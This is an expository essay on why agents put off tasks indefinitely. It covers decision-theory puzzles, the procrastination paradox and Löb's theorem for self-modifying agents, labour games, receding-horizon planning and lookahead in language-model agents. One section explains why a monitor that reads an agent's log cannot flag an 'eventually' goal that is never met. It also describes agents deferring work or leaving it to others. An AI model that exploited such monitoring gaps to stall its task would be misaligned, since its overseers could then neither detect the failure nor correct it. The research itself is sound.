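Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish two versions of the story. In the first, Eve decides about all the pieces at once, and the last step of Satan's argument doesn't follow. They compare her with a partygoer whose green trousers look better than any other pair, whatever they are worn with. If the number of possible outfits is finite, there must be a best one, and it must include the green trousers, because changing into them would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has infinitely many possible selections, and none is best. She may therefore choose a large finite number of pieces, even though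 each piece she leaves out would have been worth taking.

In the second version, Eve decides about one piece at a time. If she can bind herself to stop after some large number of pieces, such as a million, she should. If she believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because she can still revise the plan, and piece 1,000,001 is as much worth taking as the earlier ones.

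### Is the failure Eve's or the theory's?

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, and that this inability isn't a defect in her rationality. Philosophers have long known that binding helps people who expect their values to change, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before passing the Sirens. Eve needs to bind herself even though her values stay the same.

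They reject adding a rule that condemns whole sequences of choices. They argue that an agent only ever faces particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about the sequence would give it no motive at any of those times. White's proposal for the self-torturer, that each step should fit a plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, is a rule of this kind. It would condemn Eve for taking every piece. But Carlson's way of finding the stopping point wouldn't work for her. It picks the highest setting that the agent prefers to every lower one, and Eve prefers each finite number of pieces to all the smaller ones, so there is no highest one.

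Meacham objects to this defense of standard decision theory. Giving Eve the power to bind herself adds options, which makes it a different decision problem. Her success in the new problem wouldn't excuse a theory that leads her to ruin in the original one. Meacham notes that omniscience would help her too, but that nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

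Meacham proposes a rule that lets Eve avoid ruin without binding herself, which answers a possible defense of the theory that no rule could do so. The agent compares complete strategies from its initial point of view, then takes whatever action the best strategy prescribes, or a good enough strategy if none is best. The agent thus does what it would have bound itself to do, although nothing forces it to. The rule permits Eve to take the first 100 pieces, which make up nearly all of the apple, and then stop.

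Standard theory, applied at the outset, would itself recommend that Eve follow such a rule because of its expected results. Meacham counts this against the theory, and the run test supports the same conclusion. But Meacham admits that the alternative also has odd consequences. An alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar would do best by going there and not drinking, so the rule recommends going, even if he believes he will probably drink once there. Standard theory takes his probable lapse into account and recommends staying home.

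Binding has two weaknesses. It doesn't tell Eve which number to choose, since committing to a million and one pieces would be better than committing to a million. It must also be extremely reliable. If Eve has even a tiny independent chance of taking each later piece, such as one in ten million, then over infinitely many offers she is practically certain to take infinitely many pieces, and her commitment doesn't keep her in the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to the philosopher Jamie Dreier.

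### What a log can't refute

No single choice causes Eve's expulsion, and no single step makes Hutter's agent fail. Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they check programs that may run indefinitely, and they divide the requirements into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the agent deleting a customer record. If the program violates it, a finite part of the log is enough to prove the violation, and nothing the program does later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Whatever the log contains so far, the program could still satisfy this requirement later.

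"The agent eventually migrates the database" is a liveness property. Even a 30-year log without a migration doesn't refute it, because the agent could migrate the database the next day. "The agent migrates the database by step 100" also requires the agent to do something, but it is a safety property, because a log of the first 100 steps without a migration proves that the agent violated it.

A monitor that reads the database agent's log and raises an alarm only when the agent has definitely broken its instructions will never raise one for the goal "eventually migrate". A reviewer who approves or rejects each action separately has the same problem, because the agent can always run one more test and still migrate later. If the monitor raises an alarm after 100 steps without a migration, it enforces a deadline that the goal didn't contain, and it may stop an agent that would have finished at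 step 101.

A developer can learn more by examining the agent's policy. If the policy is to test every day, anyone who reads it can tell on the first morning that the agent will never meet the goal. However, a language model's policy can rarely be read this way. The developer could also require a sign of progress that the log records. For instance, the agent could start with a list of ten tests and be required to cross off at least one a day without adding any. Each day's log shows whether it has done so, and if it always does, the list is empty within ten days. The agent must then migrate the next day, which the log can also confirm.

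Some goals are harder still to monitor because no finite log can show whether the agent has succeeded or failed. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the prize, so he is indifferent each time, says "0" every time and wins nothing. An agent with a standing duty, such as checking its backups repeatedly for as long as it runs, has a goal like Fred's unless someone specifies how often to check. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that Fred was irrational not to form an intention at the start to say "1", if doing so could have made success more likely.

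### Agents that will be switched off

No real agent runs for ever, and no apple has infinitely many pieces. Hutter's agent acts instead of waiting endlessly if it knows its last step and that step stays fixed as the agent advances. Hutter says of the holiday example that the behaviour for a finite lifetime is "exactly what we want".

An agent that plans for a fixed lifetime still waits until its last step to collect its reward. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, waiting from step 100 to step 1,000 raises Hutter's reward from 0.99 to 0.999. If there is more than about a 0.9 per cent chance that someone will switch the agent off in between, it would do better to act at step 100. An agent that is wrongly certain of its lifetime ignores this risk and gets nothing if it is stopped even one step early.

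Developers usually can't tell an agent how long it will run because, as Hutter points out, people often decide that based on how well it performs. If the agent has the same known chance of surviving each step, that chance works like a geometric discount factor. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown before each step, the figures in the discounting table are the agent's expected rewards, and it should act at step 10. If it wrongly believes the risk is only 0.01 per cent, it will plan to act at step 100. This lowers its expected reward from 0.814 to 0.362, even though its reasoning from that belief is sound.

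An agent that has to learn how likely it is to be shut down at each step can end up waiting until that happens. Suppose it starts by treating every possible chance of surviving a step as equally likely. After surviving *t* steps, it should put its chance of surviving another at (*t* + 1)/(*t* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. With the button that pays *t* points after *t* steps, pressing after 8 steps earns 8 points, while waiting one more step offers a nine-in-ten chance of 9 points, worth 8.1 on average. After 98 steps, pressing earns 98 points and waiting is worth 98.01. Waiting is always slightly better, because each step the agent survives makes shutdown at the next step seem less likely.

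At the start, a plan to press the button after *t* steps is worth *t*/(*t* + 1) points, so the values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, as in Hutter's example. The agent is practically certain that someone will switch it off eventually, but it has no best time to press the button. If the true risk is 1 per cent a step, it will survive for about 100 steps on average and earn nothing. A monitor that checks only whether the agent pressed the button before shutdown will detect the failure only when the agent can no longer correct it.

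## Leaving the task to a later self or to other agents

Hutter's agent waited because its reward kept growing. An agent can also wait when it gains nothing by delaying, because it trusts a later version of itself or another agent to do the task.

The standard example is a button that someone has to press once, at any time. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants this to happen and doesn't care when. At each step it either presses the button or does nothing, and if it does nothing, its successor faces exactly the same choice at the next step. The successor may be the same program or a rewritten version of it. Pressing at the first step earns everything the agent could ever get, so this agent, unlike Hutter's, has a best option. It can still talk itself out of taking it:

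1. I needn't press now if I can prove that someone will press later.
2. My successor follows the same rule, so it will either press or have a proof that someone will press after it.
3. Whatever my successor proves is true.
4. So someone will press later, whichever of the two my successor does.
5. So I needn't press now.

Every successor can reason in the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem, called the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 technical note.

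The mistake is in step 3, which concludes that someone will press the button because the successor has a proof that someone will. The first two steps describe the agents' rule correctly, and the last two follow from the steps before them. The successor does have a proof, but it relies on what the next successor would prove, which relies on the one after that, and no proof in the chain relies on anyone pressing the button.

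### What a proof system can prove about itself

A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, and a computer can check its proofs. Peano arithmetic is a standard system for whole numbers, and ZFC is the usual one for set theory. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods as long as they don't contradict anything else it proves.

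Step 3 assumes that the successor's system is sound. If the agent and its successor use the same system, the agent has to prove that its own system is sound, and Löb's theorem rules this out. The logician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement S, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves S, then S is true" only if it already proves S itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. The same holds for stronger systems such as ZFC. If such a system proved that everything it proves is true, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

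Suppose an agent trusts that if its own proof system proves "someone will press the button", then someone will. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that someone will press the button, regardless of what anyone does.

The agents could try to avoid this by each using a different system. A theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which Yudkowsky reported in the same note, limits this approach. If every system in an infinite sequence includes Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, then all of the systems have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. None of the systems is therefore sound for the ordinary numbers.

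The button example shows why, at least when a program can list the sequence of systems. Suppose agent *n* uses system *n* and presses the button unless system *n* proves that some later agent will press it.

- System *n* proves that agent *n* + 1 will either press or have a proof, in system *n* + 1, that some later agent will press.
- System *n* also proves that system *n* + 1 is sound, so it proves that someone after agent *n* will press.
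- Agent *n* therefore doesn't press. This is true for every *n*, so nobody presses, and every system has proved something false.

The systems can still be consistent. System 0 proves that some agent presses the button, but it also proves, for each individual agent, that this agent doesn't. A proof has finitely many steps, so it can rule out the first million agents one by one but never all of them, and System 0 never derives a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built a sequence of such systems, which Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes as consistent but unsound.

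### Too little trust

An agent that doesn't trust its successors avoids the paradox but has a different problem. Suppose the database agent is considering replacing itself with a faster version before it migrates anything. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent has a safe fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action is at least as good. The faster version would follow the same rule. To approve the change, the agent must prove that whatever the faster version proves is true, which is step 3 again. If both versions use ZFC, the agent can't prove this, so it rejects the change, even if the change is harmless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

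The agent can't avoid the obstacle by checking the new version's decisions one at a time, because it would have to work out in advance everything the new version will do, and then it would hardly need the new version. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) states that the agent has to affirm any judgement the new version might make, which is harder than approving a single action.

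The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. According to Fallenstein and Soares, such a machine could approve only successors with weaker proof systems. It would also struggle to prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, because it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. An inconsistent machine can "prove" that any action is best, so by carrying on it might happen to choose the action that really is best.

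*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a research workshop, notes that most logical agents with a strict safety rule would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

The obstacle is useful in the button case, however, because the agent's fallback is to press. An agent that uses ZFC can't justify anything else, so it presses at the first step. Fallenstein and Soares describe this dilemma, in which an agent with too much trust in its successors can put a task off forever, while one with too little can't make even safe changes to itself.

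### Partial solutions

One solution is to let an agent approve only successors that use a weaker proof system than its own. System 0 is ZFC, and each further system adds the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses system 7 can then approve a successor that uses system 6, and so on down to system 0. If the agent's task is to press the button, it can put this off at most seven times, because the agent with system 0 can't approve a successor and has to press the button itself. But the agent can also change itself only seven times, which Fallenstein and Soares don't find satisfactory.

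Fallenstein describes an infinite sequence in which every system is sound, provided that ZFC is consistent. The theorem doesn't rule out this sequence because it involves less trust between systems. Each system consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom. Since every proof can be coded as a number, the axiom of system *n* can be written as: "if *n* is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then system *n* + 1 is consistent." System *n* can check the single number *n* mechanically, so it proves that the next system is consistent. It can't do this check for all numbers at once.

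Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for goals of the form "X never happens". If X did happen at some time, a system that includes arithmetic could prove this by calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that X never happens. An agent can therefore trust a consistent successor that has proved "the world is not destroyed", as long as a computation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time. Later systems in the sequence prove slightly less than earlier ones, but by a standard measure of strength the decline eventually stops.

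"Someone eventually presses the button" is a liveness property, which no finite log can refute, so it isn't a statement of this form. A proof that the successor is consistent gives the agent no reason to believe it. Adding a deadline, as in "someone presses the button by step 100", makes it a safety property. The agents can trust each other about this claim, and since their systems are sound, someone will press the button by that step.

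Discounting can have the same effect as a deadline. Suppose pressing earns 1 point at that step and every later one, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that presses at once earns 7/8 in the first three steps. A plan under which nobody has pressed by then can earn at most 1/8 in total, so the first three steps of the log are enough to prove that it is worse. In general, any plan that is worse than the fallback can be proven worse from a long enough log. Fallenstein and Soares use this to turn "this change is at least as good as my fallback" into a statement that the sound sequence can handle.

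Logicians have studied, for reasons unconnected with AI, how far such systems can prove each other sound. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, describe infinite sequences, which a program can list, where each system correctly proves that the next is sound for statements such as "X happens at some time", where a finite check settles whether X happens at a given time. No such sequence exists for the next level of complexity, which includes "from some time on, X always happens". The statement about the button in the proof above belongs to that next level, because it says that for some agent there is no proof, however long one searches. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes a much stronger kind of soundness for which no infinite sequence exists, whether or not a program can list it.

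These remedies restrict agents in odd ways. *Vingean Reflection* notes that in the infinite sequences, an agent can trust a successor only if the successor's system differs from its own, so the agent has to modify itself at every step. An alternative called parametric polymorphism lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about later decisions but not about the present one, so it couldn't save time by reusing a decision the copy had just worked out. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief, after showing that several common logics become inconsistent once an agent can form statements about its own beliefs.

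### Probabilities instead of proofs

The paradox also arises without proofs in at least one setting, which matters because real agents rarely prove anything about their future conduct. That setting uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above some threshold, even if the program consults the oracle itself. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

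Let each agent ask the oracle how likely it is that someone will press later. If the probability is below 1, the agent presses. If it is exactly 1, the agent may do as it likes. The oracle's answers have to agree with what the agents do, which rules out any answer below 1:

- Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses is below 1.
- Then the probability that agent 6 or a later one presses is also below 1.
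- Agent 5 therefore presses for certain, which contradicts the first line.

The oracle must therefore tell every agent that someone will certainly press later. No agent then has to press, and if none does, the oracle's answers still agree with one another because each is based on the next. As with proofs, the agents are then certain of a press that never happens. Fallenstein and Soares mention another system based on probabilities in which the paradox arises in almost the same form.

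Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, are more hopeful about agents that reason with probabilities, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them. They study agents that make the choices they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled every later choice isn't trusting anyone.

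An agent that chooses one action at a time has to trust its other selves, and that can go wrong. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the probability that its other self chooses green is below one-third, red has the higher expected value. An agent that thinks this both times can end up with $5 instead of $10. To show that this kind of agent wouldn't want to change itself, Demski and colleagues assume that no such problems arise. They call their results preliminary sketches and don't test them on the procrastination paradox.

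### Does the paradox matter if no chain is infinite?

No real agent has infinitely many successors. If the agents know which step is the last, the final agent presses the button because no one comes after it. The others may all wait until then, but they lose nothing by waiting if the last agent is certain to act.

Any loss from waiting also removes the paradox. If a press at the next step is worth 0.99 and a press now is worth 1, the agent can't prove that waiting is as good. The same is true if the agent sees a 1 per cent chance that all its successors will fail. But a designer may not want to use discounting for a goal such as the survival of humanity.

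The reply to these objections is that the paradox tests theories of self-trust and doesn't predict how any agent will behave. A theory is faulty if it makes an agent certain that the button will be pressed when it never is, even if only an infinite chain exposes the fault. Similarly, a formula that gives one wrong answer is wrong even if nobody will ever need that answer. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is an unrealistic model of how an agent reasons about the physical world. They expect similar problems in other kinds of reasoning because the informal argument only requires the agent to trust its successor enough.

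The reply justifies the mathematical work, but it gives no reason to expect language-model agents to put tasks off in this way. The form of step 3 may still apply to them. Suppose the database agent thinks each morning, "Tomorrow I'll either migrate or have a good reason to wait." It is treating tomorrow's reason as good merely because it will have one. The agent's log gives it good grounds to doubt the simpler forecast "I'll migrate tomorrow", but not this one, because each day the agent does have a reason to wait.

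### Leaving the work to others

In the button story, all the agents want the same thing, and pressing takes no effort. But agents that share a task may each prefer that another does the work. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025), in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study this in what they call labour games. A group has to complete U units of work within T steps. At each step, every agent either does one unit, at some loss to itself, or idles. If the group falls short, every agent receives a penalty. The agents can communicate only by working.

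Suppose the database migration has three parts (U = 3), each of which takes one agent a day, and the licence for the old system expires after ten days (T = 10). An agent loses 1 point for each day it works and 5 points if the migration fails, so it would rather do all three parts itself than let the migration fail.

If the agent knew it was alone, it wouldn't matter which three days it chose, because the work costs the same on any day. But if it is unsure whether others will help, waiting has an advantage. Someone else may do a part in the meantime, and until day 8 the agent can still finish everything alone. It therefore idles for T − U = 7 days. On day 8 it has three parts left and three days to do them, so it can't safely wait any longer. If nobody helps, it works on days 8, 9 and 10 without a break. Help from others lets it wait longer:

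| Work by others | Days the agent works | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 9, 10 | 3 |
| One part on day 4 | 9, 10 | 2 |
| One part on day 8 | 8, 10 | 2 |

The agent has no present bias and makes no false forecast. It also passes the run test, because it finishes in time and no other schedule would have reduced its own work.

Schiavone and colleagues conclude that agents with a burdensome task and no hard deadline will put it off forever. This follows from their assumption that an unfinished task carries no penalty until the end. If each agent also lost half a point for every day the old database remained, an agent that expected no help would do the work at once.

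### When the group fails

An agent in a labour game starts only if it would be willing to do all the work alone. Schiavone and colleagues measure this by the agent's capacity, which is its failure penalty divided by its cost per unit. In the example above, the capacity is 5/1 = 5, more than the three units needed.

Now suppose there are two agents and each unit of work takes 2 points from the agent that does it, so each has a capacity of 2.5. If one did two parts and the other did one, they would lose 4 and 2 points, both less than the penalty of 5 for failing. But an agent that did all three parts alone would lose 6 points, which is more than the penalty. Neither agent starts, because its first unit would be wasted if the other didn't join in. Both idle for ten days and lose 5 points each. This is a failure of the group rather than a procrastination-like failure by either agent, since neither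 could have secured a better result on its own.

When an agent starts work, it shows the others that it is willing to finish alone, but this signal may come too late to save much effort. If two agents with a capacity of 5 share the three parts, both start on day 8 and together complete two. They idle on day 9, and by the rule that Schiavone and colleagues derive, both work again on day 10, although only one part is left.

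Schiavone and colleagues also trained four software agents on the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Each agent learned separately over about 10,000 games. A game needed 10 to 12 units of work and lasted two to four more steps than it had units. Two agents had a capacity of 12, one had 6 and one had 2.

The two strongest agents each learned to do about half the work, and the other two did less than one unit per game on average. The group nearly always finished, but it soon learned to finish at the last possible step. Two agents working together could have finished in about six steps, so the group had time to finish earlier.

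The proposed remedy is to make agents optimistic, so that each assumes enough others will join in to complete the task. In the experiment, Schiavone and colleagues approximated this by cutting the cost of each agent's first unit by 90 per cent. For the two agents with a capacity of 2.5, doing all three parts alone would then cost 0.2 + 2 + 2 = 4.2 points, less than the penalty, so each would be willing to start. In the trained group, the two weaker agents now each did about one unit per game. They would also do this if they took the discounted unit and ignored the rest, so the result is weak evidence that the discount taught them to count on others.

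The discount shared the work out more evenly, but the agents still finished at the last step. Telling every agent the others' costs also spread the work more evenly, but the group seems to have failed more often. Schiavone and colleagues suggest that disclosing the costs turned the game into a contest in which each agent holds out, hoping another will give in first.

### One slip

Waiting until day 8 is harmless if every day's work succeeds, the deadline doesn't move and the old database causes no losses in the meantime. All three conditions hold in the labour game. If the work on day 10 fails, the agent has spent 3 points of effort and also incurs the penalty of 5. With one day to spare, it could have repeated the work for 1 more point of effort.

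Suppose each day's work has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the agent gets no help:

| First day of work | Days available for three parts | Chance of finishing | Expected failure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 72.9% | 1.36 |
| 7 | 4 | 94.8% | 0.26 |
| 6 | 5 | 99.1% | 0.04 |

Starting one day earlier removes about four-fifths of the risk, and starting two days earlier removes nearly all of it. An agent that knows these chances, expects no help and still waits until day 8 fails by its own standard. An agent that expects help has to weigh the work it might save by waiting against the risk. Agents that learned the game where work never fails, as in the experiment, have had no reason to leave a spare day.

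## Replanning at every step

A schedule with spare days protects an agent only if the agent keeps to it, and many agents have no lasting schedule. They plan over a window of a few steps, take the first step, move the window forward by one and plan again. Hutter notes that chess programs often use such a window to keep the search small. Engineers use the same method, called model predictive control or receding-horizon control, to run chemical plants and steer vehicles.

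Replanning at every step lets an agent respond to what it has just learned. But the agent then carries out only the first step of each plan, so it can make a good plan every time and still never reach the step the goal depends on.

### Two ways to stall

Lattimore and Hutter's two-step agent never stopped, because it always planned to stop at the next step. The same happens to an agent with a two-step window that faces Hutter's delayed reward, which is (*k* − 1)/*k* for first acting at step *k*:

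| Step | Reward for acting now | Reward for acting next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9901 |

The agent has no present bias, since it weighs both steps equally, and it predicts every reward correctly. Its only mistake is to assume that it will follow its plan. A longer window doesn't help, because with ten steps in view the agent always plans to act nine steps later.

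In the other kind of stall, the agent breaks no plans. Suppose migrating a database takes 5 points of effort, and the new system then saves 1 point a day, starting that day. An agent that plans over a four-day window calculates that migrating today would save 4 points for 5 points of effort, a loss of 1. Migrating later in the window would lose more, so it leaves the old system alone. The next day the window has moved forward a day, so the figures are the same. Over 30 days the agent gains nothing, when migrating on the first day would have gained it 25 points. With a six-day window, it would have migrated on the first day, because that would gain 1 point within the window and waiting a day would gain nothing.

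Whether this second stall is a procrastination-like failure depends on why the agent plans only four days ahead. If it cares only about the next four days, it is right not to migrate, like the least patient geometric agents in Lamont and colleagues' simulation. If it cares about all 30 days and uses the four-day window only to save computation, it has lost 25 points by its own standard. Better self-knowledge wouldn't help, because the agent already correctly predicts that it won't migrate.

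### What engineers put at the end of the window

The four-day agent fails because it treats everything after the fourth day as worthless. Engineers can correct this by adding a terminal value, which estimates the future value of the situation at the end of the window. Hutter mentions that chess programs add a similar estimate at the end of their search.

On day 1 of 30, a finished migration will save another 26 points after the window closes. The agent doesn't need to know the exact figure. If it credits a finished migration with more than 1 point, migrating today becomes its best plan. But a fixed estimate can lead to a loss later. On day 28 only 3 points of savings remain, and an agent that still added 26 would migrate at a net loss of 2 points.

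Engineers can also use a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to reach the goal by the end of the window. Suppose the agent has to copy three batches of records and can copy one a day. Each batch takes 2 points of effort, and each day that the migration is unfinished loses 1 point. Over a four-day window, doing nothing loses 4 points and finishing loses 9, so an agent without the constraint does nothing, day after day. With the constraint, its best plan is to copy a batch on each of the first three days. It still replans every morning, but it can no longer delay for ever:

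1. After the first day, the agent could follow the rest of its old plan, and then do nothing once the migration is finished.
2. Its best new plan therefore loses no more than the rest of the old plan would.
3. Each unfinished day loses at least 1 point, so the loss still to come under the best plan falls by at least 1 point a day.
4. That loss starts at 9 points and can't go below 0, so the agent finishes within nine days, however often it changes its plan.

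This guarantee requires accurate predictions and a first plan that reaches the goal, and a two-day window would be too short for such a plan. The goal must also stay reached, either on its own or through a backup method that maintains it. If a batch can fail, the rest of the old plan may no longer finish in time. The agent doesn't have to find the best plan each morning, but it must remember the rest of the old plan and replace it only with one whose loss is no greater. A terminal value can provide the same guarantee if the agent sets it to the loss from finishing with a known backup method.

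A long enough window can make these additions unnecessary. In this example, ten days would be enough, because doing nothing for ten days loses 10 points, while finishing still loses only 9.

The guarantee also requires the agent to lose something at every step before it finishes, and Hutter's delayed reward doesn't meet this condition. The two-step agent already plans to act before its window ends, so a terminal constraint changes nothing. An accurate terminal value wouldn't help either, because an agent that hasn't acted by the end of the window can still earn as close to 1 as we like. If each step of waiting lost 0.01 points, however, the two-step agent would act at step 10, because waiting another step would raise the reward by only about 0.009.

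### Rules for keeping a goal

An agent that doesn't replan at every step needs another rule for when to reconsider. Researchers began working on such rules in the 1980s, partly because thinking takes time. As Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out, the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the agent's assumptions.

Cohen and Levesque approached the problem by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their main concept is the persistent goal, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define in a slightly different form. An agent has a persistent goal to make a statement *p* true if:

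- it believes that *p* is false
- it wants *p* to be true at some point
- it continues to want this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that its reason for having the goal no longer holds

The reason can be a larger goal that *p* would serve, or a condition such as an expiry date that hasn't yet passed. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compare three degrees of commitment, in a logic that represents an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions separately:

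| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

They also describe a mixed agent that can change its ends freely but doesn't reconsider the means once it has committed to them.

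These rules are meant to stop an agent from abandoning its goal, but an agent can obey all of them and still defer it. For 30 days, the database agent believes that the migration is unfinished, wants to finish it and thinks it can. It therefore has a persistent goal, but every day it runs a test instead of finishing the migration.

Rao and Georgeff deal with deferral by adding an axiom that every intention must eventually end. A blindly committed agent may end its intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. They acknowledge that the proof holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

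The computer scientist Munindar Singh made a related objection to Cohen and Levesque's theory. Suppose an agent adopts an improbable goal, never comes to believe it impossible, and is never wrong when it believes it has succeeded. In the original theory, the goal then comes true even if the agent does nothing. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) tries to answer the objection by adding an assumption that an agent with a goal it still considers possible will at some point have a plan and believe it is carrying the plan out. This removes the absurd result by assuming that agents don't procrastinate for ever, but a designer still has to build an agent that satisfies the assumption.

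### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. Each agent needed time to plan. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed and measured the share of available points each agent won.

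The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still sound. In a fast-changing world, the cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose every target is ten steps away, and making or checking a plan takes a tenth as long as a step. The bold agent plans once per trip, while the cautious agent checks its plan before every step and starts a new trip if the target is gone.

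| Chance that the target vanishes, per step | Targets reached in 1,000 steps, bold | Targets reached in 1,000 steps, cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 86 |
| 10% | 34 | 45 |

If each check took a full step instead, the bold agent would win at both rates. The extra time would make the cautious agent miss many targets it would otherwise reach, which is the danger Bratman and colleagues described.

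Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it can't be sure when that is without reconsidering. It can instead use signals that take little computation, such as whether the target is still there, without working out a new route.

Tileworld measures only one danger of reconsidering, which is the time it takes. In Hutter's example, the agent would never act even if reconsidering took no time.

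### How a language model replans

A language-model agent chooses each action from the text its scaffold provides, typically the instructions and a record of the actions and results so far. The model can use an earlier plan only if that text includes it, and even then it may follow, revise or overlook the plan. Unlike an engineer's controller, the model doesn't plan over a fixed number of future steps, and the text it works from grows at every step, so it is hard to know how far ahead it is planning when it chooses an action.

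Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning hardly looks ahead at all. They treat it as a greedy policy, which gives each available action a score for how good it looks as a next step and takes the one with the highest score. Their proof that this can go badly wrong uses two actions, neither of which earns anything immediately:

1. Action *a* has a higher score than action *b*.
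2. After *a* the agent can earn nothing. After *b* it earns *M* points at the next step.
3. The greedy agent takes *a* and earns nothing, however large *M* is.

Beam search, which keeps several partial plans at once, has the same weakness if it ranks them by the same scores. An agent that keeps eight partial plans will discard the good one if nine others score higher at the first step. Looking one step further ahead would fix this example but doesn't work in general. Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent looking *k* steps ahead can miss every reward in a task where each one lies just beyond that range. An agent looking four steps ahead could miss five rewards in a row in a 30-step task, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task.

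These proofs apply to any agent whose scores ignore later consequences, but they don't show that a language model's scores ignore them. A model trained on many accounts of failed migrations may give a hasty first step a low score because such steps can lead to failure.

### Tests of looking ahead

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues had models answer questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. They gave each model a part of the network that always contained a route to the answer, so failures came from how the model chose its steps and not from missing information.

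Their own method, FLARE, works as follows at each step:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
2. The program simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three steps long.
3. A language model scores each future as a whole, and the program reuses earlier scores for very similar ones.
4. Each first action receives the average score of the futures that begin with it.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest average and then starts again from its new position.

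Wang and colleagues compared FLARE with greedy choice, beam search that kept eight partial plans, and a simpler method that looked two steps ahead. The "traps" in the table below are first steps that looked good but led away from the answer. Accuracy is averaged over four models and two agent frameworks on ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions typically need two to four links.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error | Accuracy |
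|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two steps ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The trap figures partly reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the traps. A step counted as a trap only if it was among those with the highest immediate scores, so a method that follows those scores was likely to choose many traps. The recovery and accuracy figures are better evidence. FLARE also had the highest average accuracy on the two other sets of questions, and the small Llama 3.1 8B often did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did choosing greedily. But the greedy agents were designed to choose greedily, so the results show that looking ahead improves on greedy choice without showing that a model left to reason in its own way chooses greedily.

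The models, from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o families, are also much weaker than those that now do software tasks lasting a day or more. And the agents could simulate each action exactly, because following a link in a known network always leads to the same place. A database agent can't predict what a migration will do as reliably.

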